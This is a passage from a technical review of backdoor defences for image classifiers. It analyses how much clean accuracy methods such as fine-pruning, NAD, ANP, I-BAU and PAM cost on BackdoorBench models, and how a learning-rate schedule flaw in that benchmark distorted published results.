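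ABL is one of three methods that don't treat the two networks in quite the same way. The twin's training set has almost no poisoned images for ABL to set aside, so ABL makes the network unlearn ordinary ones. Across seven attacks, it destroyed 41 of 50 twins, and Xu and colleagues treat its 33-point accuracy loss as a failure rather than a normal effect of the defence. ABL did not cause such damage to clean CIFAR-100 networks in Abad and colleagues' experiments, so the failure probably depends on the implementation or its settings.

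Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged five of the eleven BadNets twins as backdoored and repaired them, with an average loss of 2.71 points of clean accuracy. The figure in the table is lower because it counts every twin the method left alone as a loss of zero. The pruning threshold of the third method, ANP, depends in BackdoorBench on the measured attack success, which a real defender doesn't know.

Excluding ABL, the seven defences had an average reported loss of 2.34 points and an average clean-model loss of 1.98. In separate experiments by Xu and colleagues, which applied fine-tuning and fine-pruning at various strengths to their own ResNet-18 models at 5% poisoning, the corresponding figures were 2.51 and 2.49. On average, a network without a backdoor would have lost nearly as much accuracy. These averages are a poor guide to any single method, however, because some methods lost more on backdoored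 networks and others more on clean ones, and the differences partly cancel.

### Why the interaction is not the price of removal

The interaction is negative for SAU, I-BAU and fine-pruning, probably because the backdoored models started about two points below their twins. If a defence moves every network towards roughly the same accuracy, the one that starts lower loses less, whether or not it has a backdoor. Reading the interaction as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor itself would imply that removal raised accuracy with these three defences, which is hard to believe.

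Another option is to compare the two networks' accuracy after the defence, ignoring where they started. After I-BAU, the backdoored model was 0.21 points below its twin. The gap was 0.76 points after SAU, 2.94 after fine-tuning and 3.83 after NAD. But this comparison attributes to the defence the two points of accuracy already lost to the attack.

To test how much a network's starting accuracy affects the accuracy it loses to a defence, Xu and colleagues deliberately damaged clean networks. In one version, they gave 1% of the training images random wrong labels, which lowered accuracy by 0.38 points, close to the 0.41 points lost to poisoning in the same set of ResNet-18 experiments. The defences repaired most of the damage, and the damaged networks lost 0.28 points less than the undamaged ones. With 3% wrong labels, the damaged networks started 1.21 points lower and lost 0.65 points less.

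Another version used clean networks trained on only 90% or 75% of the data. The starting gaps were almost the same as before, at 0.38 and 1.12 points, but the defences didn't close them. These networks lost slightly more accuracy than their twins, by 0.01 and 0.25 points, though neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Neither kind of network had a backdoor, so the true accuracy loss from removal was zero in both cases. Yet the adjustment for a two-point gap would be about −1.1 points if poisoning acts like wrong labels and about +0.4 if it acts like missing data. With the first adjustment, removal accounts for 64% of the average BadNets loss, and with the second, −3%, compared with 15% with no adjustment. Xu and colleagues conclude that the share due to removal cannot be identified, and they leave the published losses uncorrected. The loss measured on a clean model avoids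 this problem because that model has no backdoor to remove.

### A learning rate that never falls

How much accuracy a clean model loses to these defences also depends on how well it was originally trained. On BackdoorBench's WaNet models, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD appear to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the same defences also improve the accuracy of the models' twins, which have no backdoor, by 1.99, 1.68 and 1.85 points respectively. They traced these gains to the benchmark's training configuration.

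Training normally starts with a high learning rate and ends with a low one, which lets the network settle and usually adds a few points of accuracy. For most attacks, BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and lowers the rate along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{100}\right)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at epoch $t$ and $\eta_0$ the starting rate, which is 0.01. By epoch 50 the rate has halved, and by the end it is close to zero.

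WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP (an attack that reduces the number of colours in the image) use a different learning-rate schedule. It cuts the rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training stops after 100 epochs, so the rate stays at 0.01 throughout. The original code for these attacks used the same milestones in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without changing the milestones. The benchmark's 2022 paper lists this schedule for WaNet and Input-Aware, but the schedule's effect on the results was easy to miss.

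On the public leaderboard, at poisoning rates of 5% or less, these three attacks produce the least accurate undefended models in 30 of 31 combinations of CIFAR dataset, network and poisoning rate. With PreAct-ResNet18, models from the other attacks are more accurate by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points on CIFAR-100. A defence that uses a falling learning rate to fine-tune one of the less accurate models from these three attacks partly finishes the model's training.

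To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules, training WaNet models with the cosine schedule and BadNets models with the schedule that never falls, and changed nothing else. Before running the swapped versions, they wrote down three predictions: the clean-model accuracy drop would turn positive for WaNet, it would turn negative for BadNets, and the WaNet twins would become more accurate. All three predictions were correct. The accuracy drops in the table are averages over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, with eleven seeds per row, and the reported losses count only the cleared runs.

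| Attack | Learning rate | Twin before defence | Twin after fine-tuning | Clean-model cost | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (benchmark setting) | 91.50% | 93.49% | −1.84 | −3.05 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.18% | 93.67% | +0.78 | −0.25 |
| BadNets | falls (benchmark setting) | 93.71% | 93.58% | +0.50 | +0.96 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09% | 93.38% | −2.08 | −2.78 |

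The schedule predicted whether the clean model lost or gained accuracy in 131 of 132 combinations of seed and defence. The exception was the clean twin of a BadNets model, which gained 0.03 points after fine-tuning. Changing one line of the configuration turned gains into losses and losses into gains, so the gain on WaNet clearly does not come from the WaNet attack itself.

The fourth column helps explain the reversal. The twins started between 91.1% and 94.2%, but after fine-tuning they all ended within 0.3 points of one another. Fine-tuning with these settings leads to about the same accuracy regardless of the starting point, so the apparent loss in accuracy depends mostly on where a model started. BackdoorBench's leaderboard shows something similar. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the undefended models span 31 points, largely because one attack, LIRA, starts at 62.5%. After fine-tuning or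 NAD, they all fall within a 3.5-point range.

The learning-rate schedule also affects the backdoor. With a falling learning rate, WaNet implanted its backdoor in all eleven seeds instead of eight, and the backdoored model's accuracy rose from 90.05% to 92.69%. On BadNets models, the three defences removed the backdoor in all 33 runs when the rate had fallen during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not. The loss in the table's last row is therefore based on fewer than half the runs.

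The reversal also appeared with BPP, CIFAR-100 and VGG19-BN. On CIFAR-100, removing the learning-rate decay from Blended models turned the clean models' average accuracy loss of 2.76 points into a gain of 5.23 points. In BackdoorBox, another toolkit, WaNet's normal 200-epoch run does include a cut in the learning rate. When Xu and colleagues stopped it at 100 epochs, the clean twin started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning then appeared to raise its accuracy by 6.10 points.

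The idea that each defence has a fixed accuracy level is less certain than the reversal of sign. I-BAU has no such level, and neither does fine-pruning on CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues predicted that networks that started with low accuracy for other reasons, such as training for only 30 epochs or the damage SIG does to its own models, would reach the same level. These networks improved, but fell short of the predicted accuracy.

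### How the fault reached published claims

DER hides this pattern because it counts a gain in clean accuracy as no change. It hid gains in 13 of 15 results for the under-trained leaderboard models, whose learning rate never fell. It hid none in the 25 results where the model was properly trained and the attack had not itself damaged accuracy. A reader who saw only the rating would have no reason to suspect that the under-trained models' accuracy was too low to begin with.

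A backdoored model whose clean accuracy starts too low hardly affects comparisons between defences on the same attack, because every defence starts from that model and all the losses shrink by the same amount. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for WaNet, only 3 of 28 pairs of defences swapped order in the DER ranking, and none of those three differences had been clear across seeds before the correction. The low starting accuracy matters when someone compares losses across attacks, averages over attacks or claims that a defence improves on the undefended model.

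*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* makes a claim of the last kind. It introduces TSBD, a two-stage defence. The first stage trains a copy of the network to fail on clean images, finds the neurons whose weights change most, and sets the most-changed of those weights to zero in the original network. The second stage fine-tunes the network while penalising large gradients. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%, which the paper presents as evidence that TSBD removes backdoors at very little cost. The average combines very different results (LF and SSBA both use faint triggers):

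| Attack | Before | After TSBD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% | 90.72% | −0.60 |
| Blended | 93.47% | 91.61% | −1.86 |
| LF | 93.19% | 91.20% | −1.99 |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 91.57% | −1.31 |
| Trojan | 93.42% | 91.76% | −1.66 |
| SIG | 84.48% | 90.41% | +5.93 |
| Input-Aware | 90.67% | 93.06% | +2.39 |
| WaNet | 91.25% | 93.26% | +2.01 |

Without Input-Aware and WaNet, TSBD's average accuracy gain of 0.36 points becomes a loss of 0.25. SIG also starts from an unusually low accuracy, because the attack itself damages the model. With SIG excluded as well, TSBD lost an average of 1.48 points on the remaining five attacks. Plain fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy than TSBD in the same experiments, at 92.13%. However, it left an attack success rate of 34.75%, compared with 2.18% for TSBD.

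Xu and colleagues ran TSBD's released code on a backdoored WaNet model and its never-poisoned twin. With the benchmark's schedule, the twin gained 1.11 points of clean accuracy, 38% of the backdoored model's gain. With a falling learning rate, the twin lost 2.59 points, so it made about 45% more mistakes on ordinary images. The TSBD paper reported that the method barely damaged a clean model. That was a different clean model, but a loss of 2.59 points is not negligible on CIFAR-10.

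*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that its method, CGD, improved clean accuracy on WaNet by 3.4% over no defence. CGD uses the image-and-text model CLIP to separate poisoned training images from clean ones. When Xu and colleagues re-ran it, the never-poisoned twin gained 2.43 points with the benchmark's schedule, or 66% of the backdoored model's gain, and lost 0.41 points with a falling learning rate. Older methods also did well on WaNet in the CGD paper's own comparison, where accuracy was 93.2% after fine-pruning and 93.4% after MCR, both higher than on BadNets.

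In both re-runs, the unpoisoned twin's accuracy gain disappeared once the learning rate fell. But CGD reduces the accuracy of a properly trained clean network very little, while TSBD reduces it several times as much. The published gains on WaNet do not show this difference.

The damage to the wider literature seems limited. Of 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench, Xu and colleagues fully read 48 that propose a defence against an existing backdoor. Thirteen of them reused the benchmark's under-trained models, and none mentioned the problem. Only the TSBD and CGD papers make a claim of no accuracy loss that clearly depends on those models. The PDB paper's average accuracy change on Tiny ImageNet is positive only because of WaNet and BPP, but Xu and colleagues didn't re-run PDB. One person did all the reading, and nobody else checked the judgements.

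### How widely the twin results apply

Every twin in these image experiments was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and most came from BackdoorBench. Xu and colleagues did not train twins on GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet-1K, and tested no vision transformers, so the clean-model accuracy losses above shouldn't be assumed to hold in those settings. They also ran a small exploratory check on language models but drew no conclusions from it.

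Some attacks have no proper control, so there is no reliable figure for how much accuracy the defence would have removed without the poisoning. Input-Aware produced no twin with an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%, even after Xu and colleagues corrected its schedule, and neither did SIG or Trojan.

Several other predictions that Xu and colleagues recorded in advance also failed. They expected the swapped schedules to have the same effect at 1% poisoning, but the models never learned most of those backdoors. They also expected heavier BadNets poisoning to increase the reported accuracy loss, but the loss fell for all eight defences when the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 20%, because the extra poison lowered the starting accuracy. A stronger attack can therefore make a defence look less harmful to accuracy. This pattern did not appear with Blended or LF, where the starting accuracy changed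 less.

Across the five attacks whose models were trained with a falling learning rate, the clean-model accuracy loss was positive for all seven defences other than ABL. Ranked from lowest to highest average loss over all the attacks tested, the seven are fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, SAU, ANP and I-BAU. The results for Blended, LF and two other attacks provide little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by removing a backdoor, because fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cleared it in only 1 of 69 runs on those four. A small reported loss there mostly reflects a backdoor that survived.

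Training a twin requires knowing which images the attacker changed, which benchmark designers know but defenders don't. Xu and colleagues therefore tried replacing the twin with an unrelated clean network that had the same design and training recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, using one such network gave an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points. That is accurate enough to recognise a two-point gain as an effect of under-training, but not to measure fine-tuning's accuracy loss of 0.13 points. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points because their results vary so much from run to run, so these methods need an average over several clean networks.

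### The expected cost when infection is uncertain

A published accuracy loss applies to a model that certainly has a backdoor. Someone who downloads a network usually doesn't know whether it has one, and may run a defence as a precaution. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected loss of clean accuracy is

$$(1-p) \times \text{clean-model cost} + p \times \text{reported loss}$$

For I-BAU with $p = 0.05$, this is

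$$0.95 \times 5.70 + 0.05 \times 3.85 \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

The table applies the formula to the BadNets results at three probabilities. The published loss of 3.85 points would be too low by almost a third. For fine-tuning, the expected loss is 0.17 points, compared with the published 1.01.

| Defence | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
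| NAD | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| SAU | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| ANP | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| I-BAU | 5.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The defence with the lowest expected accuracy loss can change with the probability of a backdoor. NAD has a higher reported loss than SAU but a much lower loss on clean models, so its expected loss is lower unless the chance of a backdoor exceeds about 77%. Expected loss is also lower for ANP than for I-BAU below about 55%, for fine-tuning than for fine-pruning below about 43%, and for NAD than for fine-pruning below about 24%. Xu and colleagues found these four reversals after their planned ranking test had failed, and none had statistical support on WaNet or Blended. The exact thresholds may therefore apply only to BadNets on CIFAR-10.

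The formula also counts only clean accuracy. At a 5% chance of infection, I-BAU's expected loss of 5.6 points may be acceptable if one successful attack would be very harmful, while fine-tuning's expected loss of 0.2 points may bring no benefit if the backdoor survives. Fine-tuning removed every backdoor in these BadNets experiments, but it removed none in eight seeds against Blended, where the attack success rate still averaged 87.5% afterwards.

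## How the loss depends on clean data and on how far removal is pushed

Most of the losses reported so far were measured with one amount of clean data and one setting per defence. Changing either can shift the loss by several percentage points for the same method on the same network. The experiments in this section vary one of them at a time to show how the loss changes.

### More clean data

Li and colleagues varied how much clean training data NAD could use. With 1% of the training data, NAD lost an average of 4.69 points of clean accuracy over six attacks, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 35.93%. With 5%, the amount used in their main comparison, both figures improved, to 2.66 points and 7.22%. With 20%, the ASR fell almost to zero. Fine-pruning gained almost nothing from data beyond 5%.

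Xu and colleagues ran a similar sweep on ten CIFAR-10 networks that had no backdoor, and on ten matching BadNets models. Fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels in the wider layers and then retrained the network for ten epochs. Plain fine-tuning also ran for ten epochs, at a learning rate of 0.02. The table gives the clean accuracy lost by the networks without a backdoor, in points, and the number of backdoored models cleared, again meaning an ASR of 5% or less. In each of three rows, one fine-pruning run did not finish.

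| Clean data | Images | Fine-pruning: clean-model cost | Backdoors cleared | Fine-tuning: clean-model cost | Backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.5% | 1,250 | 2.88 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
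| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning deletes the same share of channels in every row, so the falling loss reflects how well the network recovers afterwards. At every budget, the backdoored models' losses were within 0.33 points of the clean models' losses. Xu and colleagues also found that the headline losses in five defence papers ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 points, excluding cases where accuracy rose. Changing only the clean-data budget produces nearly that whole range on networks with no backdoor. Accuracy losses from papers that used different budgets therefore can't be compared.

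The accuracy lost to fine-tuning rises and then falls as the number of clean images grows. Ten epochs on 500 images involve too few updates to change the network much, so it keeps both its accuracy and its backdoor. With 5,000 images, the same ten epochs involve ten times as many updates, so the network changes more and loses accuracy. Only larger sets resemble the original training data closely enough to prevent this loss.

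Wu and Wang also fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 500 images at a learning rate of 0.02, but for 2,000 steps, or about 500 passes through the data instead of ten. Their BadNets model lost 6.50 points of clean accuracy and ended with an ASR of 2.95%. The BadNets models of Xu and colleagues, also using 500 images, lost 0.59 points on average, and none was cleared. The attacks and training details were not identical, but the longer run is the most likely reason for the gap.

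The bottom row of the table is a limiting case. A defender with 50,000 trusted images could simply train a new network on them.

### Stronger removal

Xu and colleagues also held the clean-data budget at 5% and varied the defence's strength on eight BadNets models. For each setting, the table gives the average accuracy loss across only the models from which it removed the backdoor. The accuracy loss for clean models was measured on the matching twins.

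| Setting | Loss on backdoored models | Clean-model cost | Backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 2 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 4.28 | 4.36 | 8 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of channels | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% | 1.12 | 1.26 | 8 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 2.08 | 1.99 | 8 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 3.43 | 3.31 | 8 of 8 |

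Pruning 20% of the channels was enough to remove the backdoor from every model, and pruning 40% tripled the loss of clean accuracy. A paper that reported only the 40% setting would therefore overstate the loss needed to remove the backdoors from these models by a factor of three. Reporting only the 10% setting would understate it, because most of the backdoors survived.

When Wu and Wang doubled the learning rate for fine-tuning, the average loss over six attacks rose from 3.53 to 7.04 points and ASR fell from 12.4% to 3.0%, the same trade-off seen earlier for Blended. ANP did better on both measures than fine-tuning at either learning rate, with a loss of 1.47 points and an ASR of 1.2%. A better method can therefore reduce both the loss and ASR, rather than trading one for the other as a change in learning rate does.

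How much accuracy stronger removal costs also depends on how much clean data is available. Xu and colleagues pruned a clean ResNet-18 with 93.6% accuracy by different amounts, then let it recover using different amounts of clean data. The table shows the accuracy it lost, in percentage points.

| Share pruned | 1% clean data | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.83 | 1.79 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
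| 40% | 9.02 | 4.63 | 2.37 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 27.83 | 12.33 | 5.60 | 1.10 |

Increasing removal from 20% to 60% lowered clean accuracy by less than one point with all the training data, but by 25 points with only 1% of it. Aggressive removal is therefore most dangerous for defenders with the least data, who also have the fewest images to detect the damage with.

The accuracy lost with NAD depends on the attention weight and the length of training. An extreme attention weight of 50,000 ruined the network. Li and colleagues also followed a BadNets model that started with 85.86% accuracy. After one epoch of NAD, its accuracy was 47.25% and its ASR 1.36%. The figures were 77.91% and 9.81% after two epochs, and 81.55% and 4.21% after five. ASR was lowest when the network was most damaged. A defender who judged NAD after one epoch would greatly overestimate the lost accuracy, since most of it returned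 by the second. When training ran for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to a teacher that was itself only partly repaired. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on validation images stops improving.

### A tolerated loss as a stopping rule

A defender who could see both accuracy and ASR would look for the weakest setting that removes the backdoor. Without the trigger, only accuracy is visible, so the usual approach is to decide in advance how much of it to give up. Let $s$ be the strength of the defence, $A(s)$ the accuracy on held-back trusted images after a repair of that strength, and $\tau$ the tolerated loss. The defender then chooses

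$$s^* = \max\{\, s : A(0) - A(s) \le \tau \,\}$$

The stopping rules for fine-pruning and for NAD's attention weight both take this form.

In the fine-pruning results above, a defender who set a limit of 1 point would prune 10% and leave most backdoors in place. With a limit of 1.5 points, the defender would prune 20% and remove all of them. With a limit of 4 points, the defender would prune 40%, which lowers accuracy by another 2.3 points for no measured benefit. The defender can't tell these cases apart, because the accuracy figures look equally reasonable in each. The rule also uses up most of the allowed accuracy loss on a network that never had a backdoor, because it doesn't depend on whether there is one.

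The rule relies on stronger settings removing more of the backdoor, which isn't always true. When Wu and Wang stopped ANP's search after only 20 steps, ASR fell as they pruned more neurons but rose again once they had pruned more than 10%. Chance can also easily shift the stopping point when the trusted set is small, since a two-point drop on 500 held-back images is just ten extra mistakes. If the suspect model is under-trained, repair may raise its accuracy, and a limit on the drop then hardly restrains the defender.

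In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested defences on ImageNet-1K and stopped any defence that lowered accuracy by more than 2%. Each defence had 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images. The attack can steer an image into any of the thousand classes, using a patch that encodes the chosen class. With 2,000 poisoned images, or 0.16% of the training set, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 68.94% and an attack success rate of 80.1%.

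Within that limit, no defence came close to removing the backdoor. ASR was still 70.1% after Neural Cleanse, 70.3% after fine-tuning, 73.5% after fine-pruning and 73.9% after NAD. When the attacker had poisoned 5,000 or 8,000 images, none of the four lowered ASR by more than one point. Neural Cleanse was at a particular disadvantage because it looks for one unusual class, and this attack targets every class.

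Schneider and colleagues found a roughly linear trade-off when they relaxed the limit for fine-tuning, with each further loss of accuracy bringing a similar fall in ASR. There was therefore no setting like 20% pruning on CIFAR-10, which removed most of the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, and the limit largely determined the result. This helps explain why, in the benchmark by Abad and colleagues, NAD's default settings left ImageNet-1K networks with 0.1% accuracy. NAD destroyed the classifier when it had no limit and left the backdoor working under a strict one. But the two experiments used different attacks and settings, so they don't lie on one measured curve.

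Fine-tuning could remove the universal backdoor completely within the 2% limit, but only with about 40% of the training set as clean data. That is 512,466 images, which few defenders could check by hand.

### Setting ANP's threshold without the trigger

Wu and Wang found that Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gave high accuracy and a low attack success rate at any pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 on four networks attacked with BadNets. They suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attack can plant a known backdoor, tune ANP against it and reuse the settings.

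Xu and colleagues found that ANP reduced clean-model accuracy by 2.49 points for BadNets twins and 1.78 points for WaNet twins when the threshold was set from the measured ASR, as in BackdoorBench. The reductions rose to 6.44 and 6.79 points when the threshold was set without any information about ASR. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would give results within a point of each other. ANP's apparently modest accuracy loss in the benchmark therefore depends partly on information that a real defender lacks.

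They also tried a two-point limit on accuracy loss with their own ResNet-18 models, choosing the heaviest pruning that stayed within it on the defender's data. ANP then lost 2.00 points but cleared only 3 of 14 models and left an average ASR of 51%. When they forced it to prune 20% of the neurons, it cleared 5 of 8 models but lost 7.67 points and destroyed two of the networks. Neither setting reproduced the low loss and low ASR that Wu and Wang reported. The implementations differ, and ANP may work better with more careful tuning, but a defender would have to tune it without seeing whether that helped.

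### Whether the removal lasts

A low ASR immediately after repair may also make the repair look more successful than it was. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly trained repaired networks further on data that included some poisoned images. The backdoor returned in most of them, whereas networks that had never been poisoned did not acquire one from the same training. The repairs had evidently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Because the extra data contained poisoned images, the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images would revive a backdoor.

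The usual repairs leave a network too close to the backdoored model. Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. With the usual repairs, more than 20% of attacks succeeded once the original made up over half of the blend. After fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the true trigger, few attacks succeeded until the original made up more than 80%.

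Their own defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the weights further away. It first reconstructs an approximate trigger. At each training step, it computes the gradient at the weights

$$\tilde{W} = W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert_2}$$

and applies that gradient to $W$. Here $W$ stands for the current weights, $W_0$ for the backdoored ones and $\rho$ for the size of a step back towards them. The backdoor is stronger at $\tilde{W}$ than at $W$, so training continues to act on it after it has become hard to detect at $W$ itself.

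The table gives accuracy losses at 5% poisoning, averaged over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. BTI reconstructs a trigger and trains against it, and FST fine-tunes the network while deliberately shifting its features. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Backdoor stayed out | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
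|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the true trigger | yes | 1.05 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| PAM | mostly | 1.89 | 3.27 | 4.87 |
| BTI | no | 1.94 | 3.22 | 4.40 |
| FT-SAM | no | 1.50 | 2.44 | 2.56 |
| FST | no | 0.59 | 5.84 | 7.18 |

After the further training, PAM's average ASR was still below 8% on every dataset. Min and colleagues describe its accuracy loss as around 2%, which fits CIFAR-10 but not the other two datasets. How much extra accuracy is lost for this durability depends on which method PAM is compared with. PAM uses BTI's reconstructed triggers, and it loses no more accuracy than BTI on CIFAR-10 and about half a point more on Tiny ImageNet. Compared with FT-SAM, it loses 0.4 points more on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 more on Tiny ImageNet. The top row shows that a defender who knew the exact trigger would still have lost 1 to 2.5 points with this method, and that not knowing it roughly doubles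 the loss on Tiny ImageNet.

A larger $\rho$ makes the repair more durable and costs more accuracy. For a Blended model that started at 94.77%, the results were:

| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
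| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Immediately after repair, steps of 0.3 and 0.5 look almost equally good. The difference appears only after further training, when the backdoor returns about four times as often with the smaller step, and a defender can't run that test without poisoned images.

Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a floor such as 92%. A defender who takes the largest value that meets this floor would choose 0.7 here and lose 2.65 points of accuracy, although 0.5 was nearly as durable and lost only 1.43. Whether a model meets a fixed floor also depends on its accuracy before repair. One of their models, attacked with LC at 10% poisoning, started at only 85.80%. PAM raised it to 91.06%, which is still below the floor.

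## Repairing a backdoored model with a clean teacher of another architecture

Plain fine-tuning trains a network only to predict the correct labels of clean images. Distillation also trains the network, called the student, to match the activations or outputs of a second network, called the teacher. The teacher is usually accurate and larger than the student. In backdoor removal, as *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) notes, the defender normally has no backdoor-free teacher. The defender has to make one by cleaning the suspect network or training a new network on the small trusted set. This teacher is usually less accurate than the backdoored network, so the student can lose accuracy by imitating it.

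### How neural attention distillation works

NAD, the method of Li and colleagues, makes its teacher from the suspect network:

1. The defender copies the backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy on the clean images for ten epochs. The copy becomes the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. The defender passes each clean image through the teacher and the original network, and computes an attention map at several depths in both.
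3. The defender trains the original backdoored network, which is the student, to classify the images correctly and to match the teacher's maps.

An attention map shows where in the image a layer's activations are strong. A convolutional layer outputs $C$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ activations. NAD adds up their squares, which turns the channels into a single grid:

$$\mathcal{A}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i^l|^2$$

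where $F^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $F_i^l$ its $i$-th channel. If two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at some position, the map's value there is 25. The distance between the teacher's map and the student's is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F_T^l, F_S^l) = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student. Dividing each map by its own length leaves only its pattern. Suppose a map has just two positions, with values (4, 3) in the teacher and (3, 4) in the student. The normalised maps are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is about 0.28. Doubling all the teacher's activations would quadruple its map but leave the distance unchanged.

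The student's total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}\big(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ the cross-entropy loss, $K$ the number of depths at which the maps are compared and $\beta$ the weight of the attention term. The networks in the paper have three groups of layers, so $K$ is 3.

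NAD can use a teacher of another architecture because it sums over channels to make its attention maps, so the teacher and student can have different numbers of channels. Only the height and width of their maps have to match.

Matching raw activations instead of attention maps hardly affects the backdoor. On a BadNets model that started with 85.65% clean accuracy, matching raw activations left 82.66% accuracy and a 98.44% attack success rate, compared with 81.85% and 3.81% for attention maps. Li and colleagues argue that the summed map includes the backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them, so training can still correct them. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation. A neuron that is inactive on clean images therefore gets almost no correction through the map.

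Li and colleagues also compared summing over channels with averaging. Averaging only divides the map by $C$, which the normalisation cancels, so both versions should work equally well. Yet without the squares, ASR after five epochs was 12.28% with the average and 6.89% with the sum. The gap must come from chance or details of the code, so a difference of a few points in ASR between single runs means little. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.25 points across the four versions they tried.

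With a fine-tuned teacher, most of the accuracy loss seems to come from the fine-tuning that produces the teacher. Plain fine-tuning left the BadNets model with 81.22% accuracy, and NAD left it with 81.17%, a loss of 4.48 points. (Another table in the paper gives 81.85% for NAD, a loss of 3.80 points.) The student had a much weaker backdoor than the fine-tuned network, with an ASR of 4.77% instead of 17.18%. Retraining with the true trigger and correct labels still gave only 82.14% accuracy, so not knowing the trigger explains little of NAD's loss.

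### Five teacher architectures

Li and colleagues tested whether the teacher can have a different architecture from the student. The student was again the WRN-16-1 BadNets model with 85.65% accuracy. In the name of a wide residual network (WRN), the first number is the depth in layers and the second multiplies the number of channels, so WRN-16-1 has 64 channels in its last group of layers and WRN-16-2 has 128.

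A teacher with a different architecture can't start as a copy of the backdoored network, so Li and colleagues trained all five teachers, including one with the student's architecture, from scratch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The last row of the table adds the fine-tuned teacher from their main experiment. That teacher's accuracy is estimated from plain fine-tuning.

| Teacher | Difference from student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy after NAD | Loss (points) | ASR after NAD |
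|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | shallower, wider | 63.78% | 78.36% | 7.29 | 4.68% |
| WRN-16-1 | none | 61.21% | 74.53% | 11.12 | 4.55% |
| WRN-16-2 | wider | 64.25% | 78.68% | 6.97 | 3.04% |
| WRN-40-1 | deeper | 63.35% | 78.87% | 6.78 | 2.95% |
| WRN-40-2 | deeper, wider | 64.53% | 79.07% | 6.58 | 3.74% |
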